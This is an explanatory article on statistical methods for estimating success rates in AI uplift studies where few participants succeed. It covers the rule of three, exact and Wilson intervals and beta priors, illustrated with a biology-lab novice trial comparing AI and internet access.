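# Estimating success rates when almost no uplift-study participants succeed

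## Why a count near zero is hard to interpret

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use "uplift" to mean a gain in human capability from AI access, and care mainly about gains that could create or worsen a risk. The tasks in these studies therefore stand in for steps towards serious harm, such as completing a long laboratory workflow or writing a working software exploit. They are hard, and often few or no participants complete them. Researchers want to know the success rate, which is the probability that a person drawn from the studied population completes the task under the study's conditions. When nobody succeeds, or only four or five people do, the observed percentage is an unreliable estimate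 of that rate.

### Nine successes among 153 people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, from Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices tried to do laboratory biology without a teacher, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques could enrol. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had large language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

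Participants in both arms had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals. They had no protocols, technical instruction or help from other people, but they could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors judged whether each sample met the success criteria without knowing which arm it came from.

The primary endpoint was completion of three core tasks: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Four of 77 people in the AI arm completed all three (5.2%), against five of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* accurately reported this as one success fewer with AI than without. But if two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, that arm would have been ahead by 7.8% to 6.6%. Active Site warns that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

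The team had planned for many more successes. Based on pilot work, it expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish, or about 14 and 31 people, with about 75 people per arm. If the expected difference was real, a trial of that size would have had a 90% chance of producing a statistically significant result (90% power).

| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, AI plus internet | Observed, internet only | Observed, AI plus internet |
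|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Cell culture in the internet arm went roughly as planned, but success rates for cloning and virus production were less than a third of the planned rates in both arms. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because if the true rate in the internet arm had been 18.8%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed in about two trials in a thousand. Dropouts do not explain much either. The researchers counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, but among the 128 who attended regularly, the rates were still 6.3% with AI and 7.8% without. Hong and colleagues suggest that the work was considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot tests had indicated.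 The specialists and experienced forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had also expected more successes.

With successes this rare, the trial could reliably detect only very large effects. Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the internet arm's observed success rate of 6.6%, and put it at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so doubling the odds would mean a success rate of about 12% in the AI arm, and tripling them would mean about 17%. The trial would therefore have missed a true doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. These power figures are themselves uncertain, because they assume that the 6.6% rate is accurate when it is based on only five successes.

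The researchers also had to replace their preregistered z-test, which compares two proportions by treating their difference as if it followed a bell curve. That approximation is unreliable when successes are few, so they switched to Fisher's exact test before they learned who was in which arm. Given nine successes in total, Fisher's test calculates how often at least four would fall in the AI arm if AI access made no difference. The P-value was 0.759, so this would happen by chance in about three trials out of four. The result gives no sign of a benefit, but it is only weak evidence against one because the trial had just 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

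### Why rates near zero keep recurring

Hard endpoints require success at several steps in a row. A person with a 40% chance of passing each of three steps will pass all three 6.4% of the time. The effect is visible even in the ten-person pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. The task took three days, and each day's work depended on the day before. On the first attempt, four of the five people with internet access alone passed day one, but only one of those four passed day two. That person also passed day three, so one of the five finished. In the group that also had ChatGPT, all five passed day one and three finished.

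Active Site also explains its low count as the product of the success rates for the three tasks. Multiplying them works only if each rate is measured among people who passed the earlier steps. The overall rates in the internet arm (55%, 18% and 12%) multiply to 1.2%, or about one of the arm's 76 participants, but five succeeded. Successes clustered in the same participants, partly because nobody could start virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, and probably also because some people were better at laboratory work. The planning figure of 18.8% for the internet arm had allowed for some clustering; treating the three tasks as unrelated would have given 13%.

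The count also depends on the threshold researchers set for success. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial ended but before unblinding, because they had given participants only small amounts of material. Under the original threshold, the same number of participants or fewer would have succeeded.

Some study designers want almost nobody to succeed without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues list the properties of a good task and rank "resolution" second, after safety. A task has high resolution if very few or no controls can complete it. They reason that a task most people can complete without AI leaves little room for AI to make a difference. Their own task had low resolution, since three of the five controls completed it within two attempts, although an expert helped people who were stuck. They suggest adding obstacles in future, such as tighter time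 limits or incomplete supplies. Active Site deliberately made conditions very challenging.

When almost no one succeeds without AI, a study can still give a clear result if AI has a large effect. If none of 20 participants succeeded without AI and eight of 20 succeeded with it, the difference would be easy to interpret. If the effect is modest, both arms have success counts near zero, leaving few successes to compare.

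Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing does not suit uplift studies. They think people vary too much and the outcome is too difficult to measure, so researchers should instead describe in detail how participants work with the AI system. Such descriptions can show why people fail and where a safeguard might help, but not how often people would succeed, which matters to others in the field. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts a baseline for novice ability among the trial's main contributions, because people had disagreed about that ability and future trials can measure uplift against the baseline.

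### What none of 20 leaves open

Suppose 20 people attempt a task with AI and none completes it. The usual estimate of the success rate, successes divided by participants, is then 0%. Taken literally, this means nobody from this population could ever succeed, which 20 failures are not enough to establish.

The binomial model describes how such counts arise. It assumes that each of *n* people has the same probability *p* of success, and that one person's result does not affect another's. The probability of exactly *k* successes is then

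P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. For zero successes this shrinks to (1 − *p*)^*n*, because everyone has to fail. If the true rate is 5%, the probability that all 20 people fail is 0.95^20, or 36%. More than a third of studies of this size would report "0%" for a task that one person in 20 can do.

The same calculation for other rates gives:

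| True success rate | Probability of no successes among 20 people |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |

When the count is fixed and the rate varies, as it does down the table, statisticians call the formula the likelihood. It measures how well each possible rate accounts for the data. The likelihood is highest at a rate of zero, which is why the estimate is 0%, but it falls slowly as the rate rises. A rate of 1% accounts for the data almost as well, and the result would not be strange at a rate of 5%. It becomes very surprising only as the rate approaches 20%.

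Larger studies have the same problem when success rates are lower. As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest at least 100 people in the AI group for a study of a highly persistent actor, because researchers would want to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. But if the true rate is 1%, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of producing no successes. The chance is nearly the same for any large group whose size is one divided by the success rate.

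A confidence limit replaces the single estimate with a bound. The exact upper limit is the highest success rate at which a count as low as the one observed would still occur with at least a stated probability, usually 5%. If none of 20 participants succeed, the limit is just under 14%. The "95%" attached to this limit describes the method. Over many studies, limits calculated this way will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate in this study is below 14%. When there are some successes, researchers can also calculate a lower limit. Five of the 76 participants in the internet arm of the Active Site trial succeeded, and the Wilson method, which Hong and colleagues used for intervals within each arm, gives limits of 2.8% and 14.5%. The baseline for novice ability is therefore uncertain by a factor of about five.

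Assigning probabilities to possible success rates requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate before the study's data come in. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, the rate's distribution given the data.

Suppose the true success rate can only be 1% or 10%, and a researcher considers the two equally likely. The probability that all 20 participants fail is 82% if the rate is 1% and 12% if it is 10%, so seeing 20 failures raises the researcher's probability for the 1% rate from 50% to 87%. A colleague who was 90% sure of the 10% rate beforehand would still consider it 57% likely after seeing the same failures.

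Priors used in practice usually spread probability over all rates between 0 and 1. A credible bound is a value that the success rate falls below with a stated posterior probability, such as 95%. Many readers mistake a confidence limit for such a bound. A credible bound depends on the prior, however, and the dependence can be strong when there are few or no successes.

All these quantities refer to the conditions of the study. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed transcripts from the Active Site trial and found that mid-2025 models often gave participants incorrect advice, including several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The 5.2% is an estimate for novices with those older models, so a bound on it does not apply to the same novices with a newer model.

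### Five approaches and where they part

Researchers have five main ways of dealing with a count near zero. Exact bounds use only the count and the binomial model. Default priors add a standard distribution that requires no specific knowledge of the task. Informative priors add knowledge of the task from pilot data, related studies or expert forecasts. Hierarchical models estimate several tasks or people together, as Hong and colleagues did in a later analysis of their five tasks, so that results on the easier tasks inform the estimates for the harder ones. Measures of partial progress record how far each person got as well as whether they finished.

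The main disagreement is over which sources of information, beyond the count, an estimate may use. An exact bound uses only the count. An informative prior can tighten the estimate considerably, but the 18.8% figure that proved so wrong was also based on pilot data. Comparing two arms is harder still, because the ratio of two small, uncertain rates is more uncertain than either rate. The trial's 95% interval for the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The choice of method also depends on the estimate's purpose. A developer who has to rule out a 10% success rate before releasing a model needs to guard against a bound that is too low, while a team planning its next trial may do better with a realistic best guess.

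## The rule of three and exact upper limits

An exact upper limit involves no prior, so a developer who expects its model to be harmless and a critic who expects the opposite will get the same limit from the same data. If the binomial model holds, a 95% limit is also guaranteed to fall below the true success rate in at most 5% of studies. These are strong reasons to use the data alone when people disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

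### Deriving the limit

The probability that all *n* participants fail, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls as the success rate *p* rises. The limit is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking the *n*th root of both sides gives 1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*), so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 20 participants, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861 and the limit is 13.9%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Cook derives it with natural logarithms in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. Taking logs of the first equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is −2.996, or nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is close to 3 and *p* is close to 3/*n*.

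The 3 comes from the choice of a 95% confidence level. A 90% limit would be about 2.3/*n*, and a 99% limit about 4.6/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note for researchers running early clinical studies, presents a general formula as preferable to the rule of three because it works at any confidence level.

| Participants, none successful | Exact limit (one-sided 95%) | 3/*n* | Exact limit (two-sided 95%) |
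|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 52% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 77 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.7% |

The shortcut, 3/*n*, always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact formula. The difference is negligible with 77 people and about one percentage point with 20, but the shortcut is too loose to use with ten or fewer. For a group of five, the size used in the Los Alamos pilot, it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%. For three people, it gives 100%, while the exact limit is 63%. The exact formula takes seconds on a calculator, so there is no reason to use the shortcut in a small study.

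A study of 20 people also shows why the guarantee holds. The lowest limit it can produce is 13.9%, when nobody succeeds, so the limit cannot be too low if the true rate is 5% or 10%. If the true rate is 20%, the limit is too low only when nobody succeeds, which happens in 1.2% of studies. A single success raises the limit to 21.6%. The chance that the limit is too low comes closest to 5% when the true rate is just above one of the possible limits, and it never exceeds 5%.

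The guarantee applies to the unit the researchers counted. Cook explained to a reader who asked about proofreading that 200 pages without a typo give a limit of 1.5% per page, while 200 sentences without a typo give a limit of 1.5% per sentence. In an uplift study, *n* is normally the number of people, and repeated attempts by one person do not count as extra participants. The result also depends on how researchers looked for the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for people who summarise medical evidence, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were and how long the patients were followed. The equivalent questions for an uplift study are how strict the success criterion was and how much time participants had.

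### A rule from medicine

The rule comes from medicine, where the rare event is usually an injury or a side effect. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, date its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and say its origin is unknown. The standard reference is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which gave doctors the 3/*n* formula and the name "rule of three".

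Twelve years later, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications. They applied it to published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They concluded that calling an operation "the method of choice" based on a single series was premature or even irresponsible.

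They recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients but noted that it was still close to the exact limit at 20. Their figure of 12% corresponds to about 25 patients, for whom the exact limit is 11.3%.

Drug companies now use the rule routinely, and according to Hammad and colleagues, regulators require it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials. Researchers also use it to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had a liver problem, the upper limit would be 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a group that size, so they added a comparison group. The same caution applies to AI studies, because an upper limit on success with AI does not show how much of that success is due to the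 AI.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, which allows a 5% chance of being too low and sets no lower limit on the rate. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% equally between its two ends. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the derivation changes the logarithm to −3.689, so the upper limit becomes about 3.7/*n*. When none of 20 participants succeed, the exact upper limit rises from 13.9% to 16.8%.

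When nobody succeeds, the lower end of the interval is zero and cannot be wrong, so the 2.5% error allowance reserved for it serves no purpose. A two-sided interval can still be reasonable because it treats every result in a paper the same way, including those with some successes. It is also the default in common statistical software such as R, whose standard exact test gives an upper limit of 16.8% when none of 20 participants succeed.

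A reader who knows the number of successes and the number of participants can recalculate either limit, but a "95% upper limit" is ambiguous if the paper doesn't say whether it is one-sided or two-sided. A limit of 17% could be a two-sided result from 20 people or a one-sided result from 16. With larger samples, the two-sided limit is about 23% higher than the one-sided limit for the same data, so two studies can appear to disagree only because they used different conventions.

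The Active Site trial uses both conventions. Hong and colleagues preregistered a one-sided test for the comparison between arms because they were asking whether AI helps, but their 95% intervals for single arms are two-sided. For example, 13.0% of the 77 people in the AI arm reached an intermediate goal in virus production, with an interval of 7.2% to 22.3%. The upper end of that interval is a one-sided 97.5% limit, so it is too high to use as a one-sided 95% limit.

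### When a few people succeed

The Clopper-Pearson limit, named after two statisticians, extends the exact limit to any count. For the four successes among 77 people in the AI arm, that means adding up the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four successes and finding the rate at which the total is 5%:

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4) = 0.05.

The upper limit has no simple formula here, so a computer searches for the true rate at which four or fewer successes would occur 5% of the time. That probability is 25% if the true rate is 8%, 11% if it is 10%, and 5% if it is 11.5%. The one-sided limit is therefore 11.5%, more than twice the observed rate of 5.2%.

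The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the AI arm, which had four successes, is 1.4% to 12.8%. The chance of four or more successes is 2.5% if the true rate is 1.4%, and the chance of four or fewer is also 2.5% if the true rate is 12.8%.

Cook told a reader that there is no equally simple rule once there are some successes. For large studies with few successes, though, it is enough to replace the 3 in the numerator with 4.7 for one success, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three or 9.2 for four. For four successes out of 77, this gives an upper limit of 11.9%, close to the exact 11.5%.

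The Wilson interval, which Hong and colleagues used for single arms, includes every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed proportion *p̂*:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error measures how much the observed proportion would vary from study to study. Wilson's method calculates it from the candidate rate *p*. The simpler textbook method, often called the Wald interval, uses the observed proportion instead, which makes the interval unreliable when that proportion is near zero.

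| Method | 4 of 77, two-sided 95% interval | 4 of 77, one-sided 95% limit | None of 20, one-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.4% to 12.8% | 11.5% | 13.9% |
| Wilson | 2.0% to 12.6% | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| Wald | 0.2% to 10.2% | 9.4% | 0% |

The Clopper-Pearson and Wilson limits are close enough with four successes that the choice between them hardly matters. With no successes, the Wald method fails because an observed proportion of zero makes the estimated standard error zero, which gives an upper limit of 0%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned medical researchers that they cannot use the usual approximate methods when no events occur.

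Wilson's method does give a usable limit when no participants succeed, but for large studies its one-sided limit is about 2.7/*n* rather than 3/*n*. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) show in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that the rule of three rests on the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, and that none of the other popular frequentist methods (those that use no prior) leads to it. A researcher who quotes 3/*n* has therefore chosen one method among several.

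When no one succeeds, the Wilson upper limit is lower than the Clopper-Pearson limit, but it can fall below the true rate more than 5% of the time. If the true rate is 12%, for example, 7.8% of studies with 20 people will have no successes, and all of them will report a one-sided Wilson limit of 11.9%, which is too low. Wilson's error rate is close to 5% when averaged over many possible true rates, which is acceptable for a team that wants a reasonable description of its data. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for ruling out a dangerous success rate.

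Tuyl and colleagues also correct a common misuse of the rule, which is to treat it as a limit on the number of successes in a second trial. If none of 100 people succeeds, the upper limit on the underlying success rate is about 3%, but the count in a second trial of 100 people would also vary by chance. They put the confidence that the second trial would have at most three successes at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a "rule of four" for predicting the count.

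The higher figure follows from a short calculation. Suppose two trials of equal size have the same low success rate and four successes between them. Each success is equally likely to fall in either trial, so the chance that all four fall in the second is (1/2)^4, or 6.25%. That is above 5%, so a result of none in the first trial and four in the second can't be ruled out at that threshold. With five successes the chance drops to about 3%, which is below the threshold.

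### Objections to relying on the limit

Hammad and colleagues remind drug-safety staff that a confidence interval is "not a probability in itself". An upper limit of 13.9% therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower.

If 1,000 studies each had 20 participants and used tasks that 20% of people can complete, about 12 of the studies would have no successes. All 12 would report an upper limit of 13.9%, which is too low, even though the method would fail in only 1.2% of the 1,000 studies. A reader who hears only about the studies with no successes, perhaps because developers publicise them as reassuring, cannot rely on the 95% guarantee.

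Defenders of the limit reply that an institution applying the same rule to many models over many years needs the long-run error rate. They can add that the misreading usually causes little numerical error, because a uniform prior gives almost the same bound. The first argument is convincing as long as the institution sees every study, but the second helps only people who find a uniform prior reasonable for the task.

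Another objection is that the limit leaves out what researchers know from other sources. If none of 20 participants succeed, the upper limit is 13.9%, whether the task is one that trained biologists often fail or one that most students can do. Hammad and colleagues describe a drug tested in 6,000 patients for six months, or 3,000 patient-years, with no cases of liver failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure normally occurs in 1 in 100,000 patient-years, the trial has ruled out only rates more than 100 times the normal rate.

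Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using upper 95% bounds to be cautious may backfire when the bounds go into later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For instance, a planner who multiplies an upper bound of 13.9% by 1,000 potential users gets 139 successes, which looks like a forecast but is based on a rate near the top of what the data allow.

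The exact limit leaves out outside knowledge, which keeps the study's evidence separate and lets readers who disagree about the background each add their own. Outside knowledge can also be wrong, as the Active Site team's planning figures were. These are good reasons to always report the exact limit. They do not show that a decision should rest on the limit alone, because a decision-maker with relevant evidence from elsewhere would then be ignoring it.

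The limit still depends partly on researchers' choices about what counts as success and whom to include. All four people who succeeded in the AI arm were among the 64 who attended regularly, so counting only those 64 raises the one-sided limit from 11.5% to 13.7%. Researchers can preregister these choices before anyone sees the results, as they can with a prior.

Critics also complain that the limit is too high to be useful in small studies. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* quotes a statistician who calls the rule's interval "very broad" in some situations, and illustrates the problem with a simulation. The simulation tested products one at a time until it found a defect, then applied the rule to the good products before it. About 95% of the limits were at or above the true defect rate. When the simulation used only the first half of each run of good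 products, the smaller sample doubled the limits, and more than 99.7% of them were at or above the true rate.

Eypasch and colleagues had already warned that a high upper limit from a small series reflects how little evidence the series contains, not a more dangerous operation. Defenders of the exact limit explain its width the same way, and they are right for a study of five people, because five failures cannot rule out a success rate of 40%.

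Some of the interval's width, however, comes from guaranteeing that the limit is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate. A study of 20 people can never produce a limit below 13.9%, so the limit is correct 100% of the time for every true rate below that, which is more than the researchers required. Getting a lower limit from the same 20 failures requires either a weaker guarantee, as in Wilson's method, or an assumption about which success rates were plausible before the study began.

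## How far the choice of default prior moves the bound

Statisticians have proposed several default priors for a success rate. These give nearly the same answer when a study has dozens of successes and dozens of failures, but not when nobody succeeds. If none of 20 participants succeed, the 95% credible bound is 13.3% or 9.0% under the two most popular defaults, and much lower under less common ones.

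### Updating a beta distribution

The usual default priors for a success rate are beta distributions. A beta distribution has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*, and its density at a success rate *p* is proportional to

*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1).

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). If both parameters are 1, the prior is uniform, with the same density at every rate. If both are below 1, the density rises without limit as the rate approaches 0 or 1. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), has this shape.

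The beta prior in the beta-binomial model is convenient because the binomial likelihood has the same form. With *s* successes among *n* people, the likelihood is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). Multiplying it by a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior adds the exponents, so the researcher gets the posterior, Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*), by adding the successes to *a* and the failures to *b*.

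If none of 20 participants succeed, a uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 21) posterior, which has a mean of 1/22, or 4.5%. The posterior probability that the success rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)^21, and setting that to 5% gives an upper bound of 13.3%. The exact limit comes from the same equation with 20 in place of 21, so the uniform prior gives the exact limit for 21 failures instead of 20.

The Jeffreys prior gives a Beta(0.5, 20.5) posterior, with a mean of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. Its bound has no simple formula, but the inverse beta function in a spreadsheet gives 9.0%. The table adds two other priors: Beta(1/3, 1/3), which keeps the posterior median close to the observed proportion once a few people have succeeded, and Beta(0.1, 0.1), whose parameters look too small to matter.

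| Prior | Prior probability of a rate below 1% | Posterior mean, none of 20 | 95% credible bound, none of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1% | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2), Jeffreys | 6% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 12% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 32% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The bounds differ because the priors put different amounts of probability on very low rates. Twenty failures are almost as likely at a rate of 1% as at a rate of 0.1%, so the data cannot correct a prior that puts too much or too little probability there.

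A researcher can check whether a prior is sensible by calculating the probabilities it gives to the possible results before the study. For a study of 20 people, the uniform prior makes every count from 0 to 20 equally likely, so the chance of no successes is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The Jeffreys prior puts that chance at 12.5%. Beta(0.1, 0.1) puts it at 36%, with another 36% for all 20 people succeeding. Although Beta(0.1, 0.1) is supposed to express no opinion, it therefore implies a 72% chance that all 20 people will get the same result, which is a strong assumption.

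### Reading the parameters as earlier participants

Because the update adds successes to *a* and failures to *b*, many people read the two parameters as results from an imaginary earlier study. Agresti (2006), in *Bayesian Inference for Categorical Data Analysis*, writes the posterior mean as a weighted average of the observed proportion and the prior mean:

(*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*) = *w* × *s*/*n* + (1 − *w*) × *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*).

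On this reading, the uniform prior counts as two earlier participants, one of whom succeeded. With 20 new participants, the observed rate of 0% gets 91% of the weight and the prior mean of 50% gets the other 9%, which again gives 4.5%. Laplace used this estimate, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), in the eighteenth century.

Reading a beta prior's parameters as a number of participants helps explain the posterior mean, but it wrongly suggests that smaller parameters always make a prior weaker. Beta(0.1, 0.1) stands for a fifth of a participant, yet it lowers the bound to 2.9%. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) describes one possible limit as both parameters shrink towards zero, a distribution with half its probability at exactly 0 and half at exactly 1. A person with that prior would be certain that either nobody or everybody can do the task.

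The priors' variances show the same thing. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of a classic trial-design problem, gives variances of 1/12 for the uniform prior and 1/8 for the Jeffreys prior. The largest possible variance for a quantity between 0 and 1 is 1/4, and only the all-or-nothing distribution, with half its weight at 0 and half at 1, reaches it.

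The number of imaginary participants also depends on how a researcher summarizes the posterior. Under the uniform prior, the posterior mean includes two imaginary participants, but the mode (the single most probable rate) includes none, because it always equals the observed proportion.

When nobody succeeds, the successes a prior adds matter far more than the failures it adds. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives the exact upper limit as a quantile of a Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s*) distribution, which is the posterior from one prior success and no prior failures. For 20 participants, adding one prior failure lowers the bound only from 13.9% to 13.3%. Also halving the prior success lowers it to 8.8%.

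### Why the Haldane prior fails at zero

Setting both parameters to zero gives the Haldane prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Its posterior mean always equals the observed proportion, so it can seem like the most neutral choice. It is also uniform in the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Agresti quotes the geneticist Haldane's reason from 1948, which was that a mutation rate was about as likely to lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million as between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. This is a reasonable starting point when a rate's order of magnitude is unknown, as it may be for some uplift tasks.

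The prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, and the posterior is improper too if a study has no successes. After 20 failures, the posterior density near zero is still proportional to 1/*p*. The area under 1/*p* is about 2.3 between 0.1% and 1%, and it is the same between 0.01% and 0.1% and over every further factor of ten toward zero. The total is therefore infinite, so the posterior can't be rescaled to 1 and has no mean or 95% bound. One success is enough to make the posterior proper. If one of the 20 people succeeds, it is Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5%.

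Using very small parameters instead of zero makes the posterior proper but not useful. With a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior, 20 failures give a 95% bound of about 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000. Twenty participants are too few to support a bound that low, and it comes almost entirely from the choice of 0.01.

According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, the uniform prior encodes the knowledge that both outcomes are possible, while the Haldane prior allows that only one is. Researchers often know which is the case. For example, novices in both arms of the Active Site trial completed all three core tasks, so a prior for a repeat of that trial need not allow for an impossible task.

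### A gap that more participants do not close

A short derivation shows that the choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors matters no less in a larger study if that study also has no successes.

The posterior density is proportional to *p*^(*a* + *s* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* + *n* − *s* − 1). When *p* is small and *n* is much larger than *b* and *s*, the second factor is close to *e*^(−*np*). The density is then roughly proportional to

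*p*^(*a* + *s* − 1) × *e*^(−*np*).

Writing *x* for *np* turns this into *x*^(*a* + *s* − 1) × *e*^(−*x*), which is the density of a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities, with shape *a* + *s*. Let *q*(*k*) be the value that a gamma variable with shape *k* falls below 95% of the time. Then

95% credible bound ≈ *q*(*a* + *s*)/*n*.

With no successes, the bound depends only on *a* and the number of participants, *n*, not on *b*. For the uniform prior, *q*(1) is 3.00, which gives the rule of three. For the Jeffreys prior, *q*(1/2) is 1.92, so the bound is about 1.9/*n*. The value of *q*(*a*) is 1.47 for Beta(1/3, 1/3) and 0.58 for Beta(0.1, 0.1).

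Both bounds are roughly a constant divided by *n*, so the Jeffreys bound is about 0.64 times the uniform one however large the study is. The approximation is rough for 20 people, where the Jeffreys bound is 32% lower, but the gap is 35% with 200 people and 36% with 2,000. The difference in percentage points shrinks from 4.2 with 20 people to about half a point with 200, but a larger study usually has a lower threshold to meet. To bring the bound below 10% without a single success, a study needs 28 participants under the uniform prior and 18 under the Jeffreys prior. To bring it below 1%, it needs 298 and 191, respectively.

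Successes close the gap, because half a prior success matters less when it is added to several real ones.

| Successes | Uniform: bound × *n* | Jeffreys: bound × *n* | Jeffreys bound as a share of uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.92 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 3.91 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 5.54 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 8.46 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 16.34 | 0.96 |

The uniform prior gives the same multipliers that approximate the exact limit, so the two methods agree closely at every count in a large study.

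In the AI arm of the Active Site trial, four of 77 people succeeded. The one-sided 95% bound is 11.4% under the uniform prior and 10.6% under the Jeffreys prior, and few decisions would depend on the difference. If none of the 77 had succeeded, the bounds would have been 3.8% and 2.5%.

According to *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples*, the prior stops mattering when the successes greatly outnumber *a* and the failures greatly outnumber *b*. A study with 2,000 failures and no successes meets only the second condition. If the true rate is above zero, a large enough study will eventually produce successes, and the bounds from different priors will converge. If researchers stop before seeing a success, the bound still depends on the prior they chose.

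### The case for the uniform prior

The uniform prior is the oldest default. According to the textbook section *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, Thomas Bayes argued in his 1763 paper that it is the right choice for someone who knows nothing about the rate. He seems to have had doubts about this, which may be partly why he did not publish the paper in his lifetime.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, defend the uniform prior for zero counts because the alternatives have infinite density at zero and so reinforce the zero count. When no one succeeds, the likelihood is already highest at a success rate of zero. The uniform prior leaves the likelihood's shape unchanged, while the Jeffreys prior multiplies it by a curve that also peaks at zero, so an unchecked assumption adds to the data's pull toward zero.

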